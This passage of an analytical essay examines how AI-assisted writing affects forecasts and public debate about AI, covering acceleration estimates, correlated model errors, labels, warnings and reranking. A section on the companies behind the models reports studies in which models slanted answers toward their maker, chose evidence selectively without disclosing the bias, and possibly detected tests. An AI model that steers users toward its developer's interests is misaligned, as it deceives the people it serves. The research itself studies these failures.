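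Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's index of test scores had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Adding that to the original rate of 1 gives 1.7, which matches the speed-up due to AI that Lifland and colleagues used. Even in the most aggressive of the group's earlier models, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

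If the estimate is right, a surprise of that size justifies a large change in a forecast. But METR's figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. If AI accounted for 80% of that acceleration too, its contribution would be a speed-up of only about 1.3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

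Google reached a different conclusion about its own work. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) lists "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" as a main finding. It also found that AI is automating some parts of the research while people remain involved. The two companies may simply differ, and Google assessed itself while an outside group assessed Anthropic.

Automating parts of a job also speeds up the whole less than one might expect. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

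overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

If AI makes a fifth of the work ten times faster, the whole job goes only about 1.2 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.82). If it does the same for half the work, the whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.55). Two companies with equally good AI could therefore get quite different results, depending on how much of their work still needs a person.

The same arithmetic may help explain why better AI has had mixed effects on productivity. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) points to a study reported by Ars Technica in October 2026, in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code. It also cites a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below the company's earlier projections. In the same year, however, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had already passed what superforecasters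 expected.

Readers can easily count the METR assessment several times. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it moved many people towards shorter timelines. Someone who reads METR, Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project may think that three sources agree, although the last two rely heavily on METR. Both add their own analysis, and Mowshowitz also cites statements by OpenAI and Anthropic.

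### More accurate for bad reasons

If most people expected too little progress, then an essay that made them expect more could have improved their forecasts even if its reasoning was poor. A simple way to score a forecast is to take the squared distance between the probability and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that one of the forecasters who gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem within the year had then read Shumer's essay and moved to 25%, just because it was so vivid:

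| Forecast | Score if AI solves one | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | (1 − 0.05)² = 0.90 | 0.05² = 0.0025 |
| 25% | (1 − 0.25)² = 0.56 | 0.25² = 0.0625 |

AI did solve a famous problem in mathematics, so the essay would have improved this forecaster's score a great deal. But a vivid account of building apps contains very little evidence about whether AI can do that, so most of this 20-point shift would be distortion.

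Such luck doesn't carry over to the next question. The same vividness could have moved the forecaster from 5% to 25% on mass unemployment by the end of 2026, and made that forecast worse. Moving from 5% to 25% improves the expected score only when the true chance is above 15%, halfway between the two. A reader who responds to evidence can change their forecast more on mathematics than on jobs, while one who responds to vividness changes both by about the same amount and would also be swayed by an equally vivid essay arguing that progress had stalled.

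Todd's results might still justify a general correction. Someone who learns that their past forecasts of AI test scores were nearly always too low has a good reason to raise the next ones, regardless of any essay. Anyone can check that record, and the forecaster can use it to work out roughly how much to adjust and on which kinds of question.

The record contains no scored forecasts of catastrophe. It might seem that superforecasters, having underestimated AI's progress, have probably underestimated its dangers too. To see how much follows, we can split the risk into two parts:

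P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(very advanced AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe | very advanced AI by 2100)

This leaves out catastrophes from weaker AI. The sceptics' final median in the forecasters' eight-week debate was a 0.12% risk, while the worried experts were at 20%. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% had put the first part at 90%, and the recent progress raises it to 99%. If the second part stays the same, the risk rises by a tenth, to about 0.13%. Nearly all of the gap between the sceptics and the worried experts must then come from the second part, which test scores and revenue figures do not measure.

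But the second part may depend on the first. If advanced AI arrives in 2027 instead of 2050, researchers will have had much less time to learn how to control it, which is why Lifland and colleagues want a pause. A sceptic who was counting on that time should raise their estimate by more than a tenth. How much more depends on how hard AI is to control, and a correct forecast about FrontierMath is weak evidence about that.

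## Effects on the debate as a whole

A public debate can go wrong even if every reader handles each article sensibly. In a healthy debate, people can tell strong arguments from weak ones, hear independent views and correct errors. Nobody has measured how machine-written prose affects these abilities in the debate about AI. The arguments for worry and for optimism therefore both rest mostly on reasoning and simple models, plus some evidence from other subjects.

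### When many authors make the same mistakes

Suppose 100 authors each estimate the year AI will overtake human experts, and a reader averages the estimates. If the authors' errors are independent, they will mostly cancel out. But if the authors got their facts and arguments from the same few language models, they will share some errors, which averaging can't remove.

Statisticians measure how large errors tend to be by their variance, σ². Suppose each author's error has this variance and any two authors' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of n errors is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², where the second term comes from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives:

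variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

The average of m independent authors would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent authors the group is worth:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 authors and a correlation of 0.1, m is 100 ÷ 10.9, or about 9. A thousand authors would barely raise m, because it can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 10 here. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) established that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

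The formula assumes that all authors are equally accurate and all pairs are equally correlated. It also leaves out any error that everyone makes on every question, such as always predicting that AI will arrive later than it does, because correlation only measures how errors vary together across questions. A group with such an error is therefore even less informative than the formula implies.

The effect depends mostly on how correlated the authors' errors would be without language models. People who write about AI read the same news and each other's work. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors, so 100 authors may have been equivalent to only three to nine independent ones before anyone used a model. If models raised the correlation from 0.1 to 0.2, the equivalent number would fall from nine to about five. But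 if models also cut the variance of each author's errors by about half, the average of their views would be as accurate as before.

Models share many of their errors. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 questions that had already been settled, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who rightly give every coin toss a 50% chance will have identical errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly argues that models may agree because some questions are easy and others hard, so whether they agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expected.

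Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had newer GPT, Claude and Grok models judge which of two answers was better. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. But shared errors do less harm when there are few of them, and the three models' majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. That is about as often as the majority vote of a more varied panel of 11 models (91.5%), which was equivalent to nearly four independent judges.

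Agreement among language models can look like stronger evidence than it is. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

All these experiments tested models that answered questions by themselves. An author who uses a model only to polish a draft probably keeps most of their own errors, so authors' errors should be much less correlated than models' errors. Nobody has measured this correlation among authors, although polishing does make texts more alike.

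Spiro also looked for signs that models' errors were spreading to people on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Across 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out, the average forecast moved towards the models' answers, but no more than expected from its general movement towards the truth. This is only weak evidence that the errors weren't spreading, because the study had just a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it used the first forecast recorded after 1 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, so they may be less likely than most people to copy a model.

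Writers have little reason to avoid shared errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. Similarly, each writer may benefit from consulting the best model while their readers lose independent views.

### Distrust of anything that looks machine-written

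Readers might respond to machine-written prose by dismissing whatever resembles it. This could distort their beliefs more than trusting it too much does. In the earlier example, strong evidence should have moved a reader from 20% to 60%. Someone who ignores the article because it sounds like ChatGPT stays at 20%, 40 points short, while the reader who was too impressed by weak evidence went only 13 points too far.

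Readers who ignore text that sounds machine-written may dismiss good arguments, including ones written by people. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (2026), a study of 25 million comments on Reddit and Hacker News, suggests that people are poor at recognizing machine-written text. The features that distinguish machine text from human text did not predict which human comments drew accusations of AI use. The share of accusations that used insulting labels such as "AI slop" rose more than tenfold.

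Some people accused of using chatbots are good writers. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes a deaf woman who relied on writing as a child because she struggled to communicate otherwise, and who is now accused when she posts "something intelligent". Dementia Researcher's *obviously chatgpt reviewers accused me of scientific fraud* is a scientist's account of peer reviewers who wrongly attributed the scientist's prose to ChatGPT.

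Experiments confirm that people think less of text when they believe a machine wrote it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. It also cites evidence that distrust of AI text arises mainly where people expect a mixture of human and machine writing, as they now do almost everywhere online. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that people's ratings of the logic in a machine-written text depended on what they already thought of AI's ability to reason. Readers who do this judge the argument partly by its source, even when they think they are judging only its logic.

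However, people can distrust a source and still respond to its arguments. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) reports an experiment in which all participants discussed a false or unsupported political belief with the same model, but some thought they were talking to a human expert or an ordinary person. The conversations reduced confidence in false beliefs regardless of who participants thought they were talking to. They were more persuasive when the model was labelled a human expert, while the ChatGPT label made them neither more nor less persuasive. So the fall in trust may lead people to dismiss fewer sound arguments than the ratings suggest, though Goel warns that this could change if the public comes to trust AI less.

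### Falling back on status

When readers can no longer tell from a text's polish how much effort went into it, they may judge it by who wrote it instead. The best evidence again comes from Freelancer.com, which in April 2023 gave some workers a tool that wrote their applications. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined more than five million applications from that year. After the launch, the correlation between how well an application was tailored to the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. The correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past work on the site, rose by 22%.

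Tailoring an application lost value even for workers who didn't use the site's tool. Some of them may have used ChatGPT, but others presumably did the work themselves and got less credit for it. Employers had a sensible reason to rely more on reputation, which is harder to fake, but Cui and colleagues note that this may favour established workers over newcomers.

Kusumegi and colleagues predict a similar shift in science, with editors relying more on authors' institutions and pedigree, but have not shown that it is happening. Having a model judge papers instead might not prevent this. *Prestige over merit* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini, acting as a reviewer, favoured authors from prestigious institutions when the papers were identical. But in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two other models gave almost the same average scores to papers with high-prestige authors,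 low-prestige authors and no names (7.44, 7.38 and 7.43 for one model).

AI can produce claims of status that readers can't check as easily as it produces polished prose. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed AI-generated comments that researchers had secretly posted on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Nearly all the comments included some claim to authority. Readers who learn to ignore such claims may trust only people with well-known names or employers. In the debate about AI, many of those people work for companies that sell it, and an unknown writer with a better argument would struggle to be heard.

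### The case for optimism

Language models could also make public debate much better. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford argues that the research on persuasion is good news for human reason. The essay discusses Hackenburg and colleagues' UK study, in which telling models to use facts worked best, and another 2025 study, by Lin and colleagues, of conversations about elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the US conversations, the models relied mainly on politeness and evidence. Stafford concludes that models persuade as people do, by giving reasons, and have no secret way of controlling people, though they can reach far more people at once.

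If that is right, anyone with a question about AI can get relevant facts and a patient reply to their objections, which used to require an expert. Both sides can use the same tools, so people who hear one side will often hear the other. Stafford compares models to books, which can also contain lies, and expects a model that often misleads people to lose their trust. Over time, the case that best fits the facts should have the advantage.

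Models also help people who have something to say but find it hard to write. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% to 89% more papers after they started using a model, depending on the website. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increase was 24% to 46%. The doubts about how the study dated the start of model use also apply here, but they would not obviously explain the difference between the groups. If some of the new authors bring different knowledge, their errors may be less correlated with everyone else's, which would make the debate more informative.

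Some evidence suggests that models broaden what people read and discuss. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing read more recent papers and 26% more books than those who came through Google. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) found that model-assisted papers in health informatics cited a broader range of work and had authors from more parts of the world, though its data can't show whether the models caused this. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025), a bot brought more arguments into discussions even when people knew it was AI.

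### What the optimistic case needs

The claims have to be accurate, and about a fifth of those in the UK study were not. Stafford acknowledges that models can lose accuracy as they become more persuasive, and likens this to bullshit in the philosophical sense of talk that is indifferent to truth. References don't solve the problem if nobody opens them. Kubsch cites a check that found 44.5% of the references were fabricated in research proposals that a leading model wrote without access to the literature. Stafford expects unreliable models to lose people's trust, but people first have to discover the errors, which may take years for a forecast about AI.

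Readers also need competing sources. The reader whom a one-sided article moved from 20% to 46% would return to 20% after reading a second article with the three facts the first left out. The same model could write both articles without harm, as long as each contains real evidence and the same person reads both. In an election, the opposing campaign will usually make sure voters hear its side. But someone who follows only a few like-minded writers on AI may never see the second article.

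Finally, public debate depends on enough people checking what they read. Kubsch points out that when members of a community check each other's work, nobody has to catch every error, because someone else may catch it later. In a simple model, each reader of an article has a 1% chance of checking a false claim and publishing a correction. With 200 readers, the chance that at least one does so is 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If machine writing produces ten times as many articles for the same audience, each has 20 readers and the chance falls to 18%.

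But models can also make checking easier. If they raised each reader's chance of checking from 1% to 10%, 20 readers would be enough to restore the original figure, at 88%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes independent checks. If everyone checks with the same model, and that model makes the same error, twenty checks may be no better than one. Kubsch also argues that people with more knowledge are better placed to check what AI tells them, so the benefits may go mostly to people who are already well informed.

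### The companies behind the models

The debate about AI is unusual because the companies that make the writing tools have a great deal to gain or lose from what people conclude. That stake does not prove that their models are biased, but researchers have found some slant.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) prompted 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models scored how favourable each answer was. Models from four companies discussed their own maker more favourably than expected, given how they discussed other companies and how other models discussed their maker. On a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means complete favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Finke and Casper found no such effect for Google, Meta or Alibaba.

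OpenAI's published rules forbid its models from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Finke and Casper don't know whether any company intended the favouritism. It could be unintended, for example if it came from training on text written by employees. The newest models from the four companies showed the least of it, perhaps because they have improved or because they are better at detecting tests.

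*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a question closer to AI timelines. The models were shown a post by Gary Marcus arguing that language models will not lead to artificial general intelligence, and were asked for the probability that any company would achieve it with language models. Only the company tagged in the post varied, which should not have affected the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave higher probabilities when the post tagged Anthropic, their maker. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Claude models also rated an AI bubble as less likely to burst when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic.

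The models mostly did not disclose the bias in the question about general intelligence. Betley and colleagues say the effects in their tests were often small. They also say they developed most of the tests on Claude, so the comparison between companies isn't entirely fair.

Another of their tests shows how the choice of evidence can slant an answer. A user asked for research to help choose between an interesting job and a duller, better-paid one. When the duller job was at Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers mentioned a paper about how employees can make their work more meaningful, compared with only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. A reader who checked the reference would find a real paper and no sign of bias.

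Models may favour the AI industry as a whole when they write about timelines and risk, but this is unproven. The finding that models overestimate salaries in AI jobs suggests such a slant, but estimating salaries is very different from judging the risk of extinction. It is also unclear which slant would serve a company's interests. A company benefits if customers and investors expect its products to become very capable soon, and may suffer if voters think those products are dangerous enough to restrict. But warnings about danger can make a product sound powerful, and strict rules may hurt smaller competitors more.

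A slant shared by all the companies' models would be more serious for public debate than favouritism towards one company. If each model favours its own maker, the biases partly cancel out among authors who use different models. A shared slant would not cancel out, and tests that only change the company's name would not detect it. Researchers could look for it in forecasts of AI test scores, which they can eventually compare with the actual scores. They have no such check on estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

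## Tests of possible remedies

Most proposals for protecting readers from misleading machine-written text either tell readers more about the text or change how people produce it. A good remedy should bring the change in readers' beliefs closer to what the evidence warrants. Most experiments have measured only whether people change their minds less, but readers can also be wrong because they change their minds too little.

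### Labels

The simplest remedy is to tell readers that AI wrote the text. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,601 Americans in 2024. Participants read a machine-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label.

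The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. The group with the AI label and the group with no label differed by only 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label also had no detectable effect on how accurate people judged the message to be or whether they wanted to share it. Disbelief can't explain the lack of effect, since 92% of those who saw a label believed it.

The result rules out a large effect, but a smaller one could still matter. The interval includes an effect large enough to cancel the whole 1.41-point advantage of AI-assisted paragraphs in the test by Röttger and colleagues. Gallegos and colleagues also called the AI an "expert", which may have offset any distrust, so a plainer label might have a larger effect.

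Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. In an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with one. People learned very little from the label, because at least 98% of each group knew they had been talking to AI. Readers of a written message are less sure whether AI wrote it. In a study by Gallegos and colleagues, 31% of participants who saw no label thought AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the rest didn't know.

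Some studies have found that labels do make text less persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes an experiment in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they thought AI had written them, especially compared with arguments attributed to a human expert. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports a similar result for texts that correct false health claims, although strong arguments partly offset the effect. People may care more about the source of health advice than of an argument about college sports. The results may also depend on what is measured, since people can rate a message as unpersuasive and still change their minds. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which tested labels on a representative sample of UK adults, found that they made an article seem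 less accurate but had few wider effects.

Labelling an argument as AI-written can even make readers more receptive to it. Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes four experiments by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek in which participants read an argument against their own position. A supporter of vaccines, for example, might read the case against vaccination. People who believed AI wrote the argument were more open to it, more willing to share it and less hostile to the other side. They thought AI was better informed than a person, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

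Tormala points out that this could help false arguments as well as true ones. That could be a particular problem when the subject is AI, because a reader may regard a language model as neutral on how soon AI will overtake human experts, although the company that made it has a great deal at stake. The experiments measured openness and hostility rather than changes in people's opinions on the policies, so they don't contradict Gallegos and colleagues' result. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* did measure opinions, and found that people who thought their opponent in a debate was an AI moved further towards its position. This is only a correlation, and some people may have decided that their opponent was an AI because it argued well.

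Labels can also mislead people about unlabelled text. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research which found that when only some items have a warning, people trust the others more, even after researchers explain how the labelling works. Suppose half of all articles are machine-written, and a detector catches 60% of them and never flags a human-written one. Of every 100 articles, 30 will have a label and 70 won't, but 20 of those 70 will also be machine-written. A reader who assumes people wrote all the unlabelled articles will be wrong about 29% of them.

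### Warnings

People resist a machine's arguments more when they know its purpose. In the chatbot experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a third group saw the AI label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim. The chatbot moved this group's opinions by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. These participants also argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. Disclosing its aims might therefore put an honest campaign at a disadvantage. Disclosure doesn't always have this effect, though. When Costello and colleagues presented a conversation with an AI as a debate, its arguments against conspiracy theories worked just as well.

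A general warning may be enough. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed a political subject with a model that usually argued against their opinion. Some first read a warning that language models can sound confident and persuasive but aren't always accurate or balanced. It added that models can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

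In the second experiment, another group read the same text plus a more specific warning that "the AI was instructed to persuade you to AGREE" (or disagree) with a particular claim. The general warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). When Orchinik and Rand averaged the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was only 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4-point change without a warning. The two calculations weight the topics differently, so the 48% figure is rough. The warnings did not detectably reduce people's general trust in AI.

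These results don't show whether the warnings made people more accurate, because most of the questions had no agreed right answer. Suppose a warning halves every shift in belief. The reader who went from 20% to 40% on weak evidence, when 27% was warranted, would now stop at 30%, and the error would fall from 13 points to three. But if the evidence had warranted 60%, the same warning would leave the reader 30 points too low instead of 20. To make readers more accurate in both cases, a warning has to make them discount weak arguments more than strong ones.

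People who saw the chatbot's instructions knew that it was arguing for one side, which is a good reason to discount its arguments. Some of the reduction was therefore probably justified, but the experiment didn't measure how much.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, come closer to testing accuracy. Their 2,144 American participants each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 then tried to persuade them of the economists' view, with instructions to stay truthful. Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

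| Screen before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| No information | 1.20 |
| AI may be biased despite efforts to prevent it | About 1.17 |
| ChatGPT's training data lean towards the opposing party | 0.93 |
| The same, plus details linking OpenAI's head to that party | 0.86 |

The strongest warning reduced the correction by 28%. Among people who had held the misconception firmly, the share who gave it up completely fell from 34% to 22%. If the economists are right, the warning left people less accurate than they would have been without it. They still listened to the model, but they wrote and argued more.

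The details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, were true. Republicans read that he had donated to many Democrats, and Democrats read that he had donated to President Trump's inaugural fund. So a warning can mislead people with selected facts, just as an article can.

It is unclear why the even-handed notice in the second row had no effect when Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked. DiGiuseppe and Robison's notice mentioned efforts to keep AI balanced and advised people to treat it as a helpful tool, not a definitive source of truth. Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned motives and manipulation, and people may become resistant only when they suspect a motive. But the studies used different topics, and mistaken beliefs about economics may respond differently from political opinions.

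Warning people about a fault in an AI doesn't always reduce its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people who read that an AI tended to flatter its users trusted it slightly less, but its advice influenced them about as much as before.

The writer's motive is usually the one that matters in an article about AI. A note about Matt Shumer's commercial interest in AI would give readers of his essay a better reason for caution than a note that Claude helped with the wording.

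### Displays of evidence

A website could also show readers how well sources support a text. *Beyond "Made with AI"* tested this with its 81 participants, who each read short summaries about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. Some of the summaries were true, and others were fluent inventions that mentioned, for example, a Chinese dynasty that never existed. Each participant saw one summary with no signal, one with a "Made with AI" banner and one with a panel showing how many of its claims had support from sources. They rated how factual each summary was, from 0 to 10:

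| What readers saw | False summaries | True summaries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
| Evidence panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

The paper takes the first row as confirmation that readers fall into a "fluency trap", but this baseline is weak evidence. Only about 54 people rated a false summary without a signal, and about 27 rated a true one. The reported effect size implies a rough 95% interval for the difference, from 1.6 points in favour of the false summaries to 0.6 points in favour of the true ones. A study of this size could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.6 points or more.

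The comparison has other problems. Of the summaries shown without a signal, all the true ones were about quantum computing and all the false ones were about silk or matcha, so readers may just have found quantum computing harder to believe. The study also had no clumsily written version. The researchers excluded experts on the topics, and someone who knows little about ancient China can't spot an invented dynasty however badly the text is written. So even a large study with this design couldn't show that fluency caused the failure.

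The evidence panel made a large difference, but it was always right, because the researchers displayed a full score beside every true summary and a zero beside every false one. They wanted to know whether people would use a reliable signal, and people did, but producing such a signal automatically is much harder.

The paper's automatic system splits a text into separate claims and searches the web for each one. It gives more weight to sources with a good reputation and to results that share key words with the claim. It also has the language model answer the same question five times, which gives ten pairs of answers to compare. In simplified form:

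score = share of pairs that don't contradict each other × strength of the evidence

Both parts range from 0 to 1. If three of the ten pairs contradict each other and the evidence strength is 0.9, the score is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

The researchers tested the system on 200 machine-written answers, 41 of them false, and it did little better than chance. Given a random true answer and a random false one, it would score the true one higher about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. The evidence part alone scored 47% on this measure, possibly because many web pages support popular misconceptions. Checking for contradictions alone worked better, at 60%. If readers trusted this system as much as they trusted the perfect panel, it could easily mislead them.

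Even a perfect version of the display would miss selective arguments. The article that moved a reader from 20% to 46% with three true facts would get a full score for evidence, because every claim in it has good support. No source can verify today that AI will overtake human experts by 2030, so the display could only check the claims behind that forecast. Showing readers the best evidence on the other side might be more useful, but this study didn't try that.

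### Changes to the writing tool

Developers could try to make AI writing tools distort text less, instead of helping readers cope with the distortion. Most writers in the main study by Röttger and colleagues disliked the idea of AI making them seem more extreme, so the researchers tried to prevent it.

The first remedy tested was a warning to the writers. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some had to acknowledge a pop-up notice before editing the AI's paragraph, and again before choosing between that paragraph and their own. One version warned that "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". Writers who saw no notice edited 23.1% of the paragraphs and preferred the AI's version 57.8% of the time. None of the notices changed either figure significantly.

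In another follow-up, with 769 writers, the researchers added a 113-word instruction to the model's prompt, telling it to preserve the writer's position. AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme without the instruction and 6.2 points more extreme with it. The instruction may have helped a little, since a difference this large would occur only about 8% of the time if it had no effect, but Röttger and colleagues call it ineffective.

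Reranking worked better, reducing the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. The researchers used readers' ratings from the main study to train two more models. One predicts the position readers will see in an AI-written paragraph, and the other uses the writer's bullet points to predict the position readers would have seen in the writer's own paragraph. The tool generates several paragraphs and keeps the one for which the two predictions are closest.

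However, writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own less often with reranking (48.8% of the time) than without it (58.9%). Reranking also removed about 27% of the improvement in how clear and confident writers seemed, and 17% of the improvement in how knowledgeable they seemed. These impressions tend to go together, so it is hard to reduce one without reducing the others. Röttger and colleagues conclude that AI companies will have little incentive to build less distorting tools unless someone solves this problem.

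A tool that adds less confidence to a forecast may give readers a more accurate idea of how sure the forecaster is, so some of what the writers lost might benefit readers. A loss of clarity is more likely to harm them. The study measured how writers came across but not what readers came to believe, so we don't know whether reranking would bring the change in readers' beliefs closer to the warranted shift.

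None of these fixes deals directly with edits that change a claim. A writing tool could list every number, hedge and condition it had added, removed or altered, and ask the writer to approve each one. The student who wrote about self-driving cars would have seen from such a list that the tool had removed "perhaps". Some writers would approve everything without reading it, but a list of changes may be harder to ignore than a general notice.

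### Correcting for style

Chatbot rankings have a similar problem with style. Websites such as Chatbot Arena show people two answers to the same question, from models they don't identify, and ask which is better. People tend to prefer long answers with plenty of headings and lists, so a model can rise in the rankings by changing its format. To correct for this, statisticians estimate how often each model would win if the answers had the same style:

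P(A beats B) = σ(βA − βB + γ × style difference)

βA and βB are the quality scores of the two models. The style difference could be how much longer A's answer is, and γ measures how strongly that is associated with people's choices. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), so a total of zero gives 50%.

Suppose model A wins 64% of its comparisons with model B. The total in the brackets must then be about 0.575. If A's answers are longer and length adds 0.4 to that total, 0.175 remains for quality. If both models' answers were the same length, A would win about 54% of the time.

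The method can separate length from quality because each model's answers vary in length. If A beats B more often when A's answer is longer, γ will be positive. If A's answers were always longer than B's by the same amount, comparing the two couldn't show whether A was winning because of length or quality.

DiGiuseppe and Robison used this kind of model without the style term. They had an AI compare pairs of transcripts from their experiment and pick the participant who argued more. People who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and ranked as more argumentative. Adding a term for length would help show whether they really argued more or ranked higher partly because their replies were longer.

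The correction can also remove real differences in quality. A longer answer may be better because it contains more useful facts, and the correction would then treat part of its quality as style. The corrected ranking also still measures what people prefer, which may not be what is true.

A reader with two articles about AI has too little data to estimate γ, but can still try to subtract the effect of style. The bracketed quantities are log odds, so subtracting one means dividing the odds. The reader who moved from 20% to 40% ended with odds of about 0.67. If that reader guesses that polish had as much influence as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.4, the rough figure for repetition in the laboratory, dividing 0.67 by 1.4 gives odds of about 0.48. That is a probability of 32%, which is closer than 40% to the warranted 27%.

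The 1.4 figure is the weak point because nobody has measured the right value for polished articles about AI, and using it would worsen the error of a reader who was already too sceptical of clear writing. It may be more practical to list an article's claims, hedges and sources in plain words before deciding how much to change an estimate. Such lists also make it easier to compare two articles that disagree. Having a language model make the list is risky, because models often drop hedges when they summarise.

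### Forum rules

LessWrong and the EA Forum, two online forums where people debate AI timelines and risk, have introduced rules for machine-written posts. The EA Forum is part of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the best ways to do good.

LessWrong's 2025 policy barred first-time writers from using any AI-written text. Established users could use it if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the post and left out whatever they couldn't verify. The policy suggested spending at least one minute per 50 words, or 100 minutes on an essay as long as Shumer's. It also ruled out the typical style of an AI assistant. When LessWrong revised the policy in 2026, it acknowledged that the style rule had in practice banned AI writing, and that moderators had enforced the ban very inconsistently against established users.

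The 2026 rules require authors to put text that a model wrote or substantially edited in a marked block that names the model. Authors may still use a model for light editing or research without marking the text. Software now checks established users' posts as well as newcomers', and automatically rejects those whose machine-writing scores are too high.

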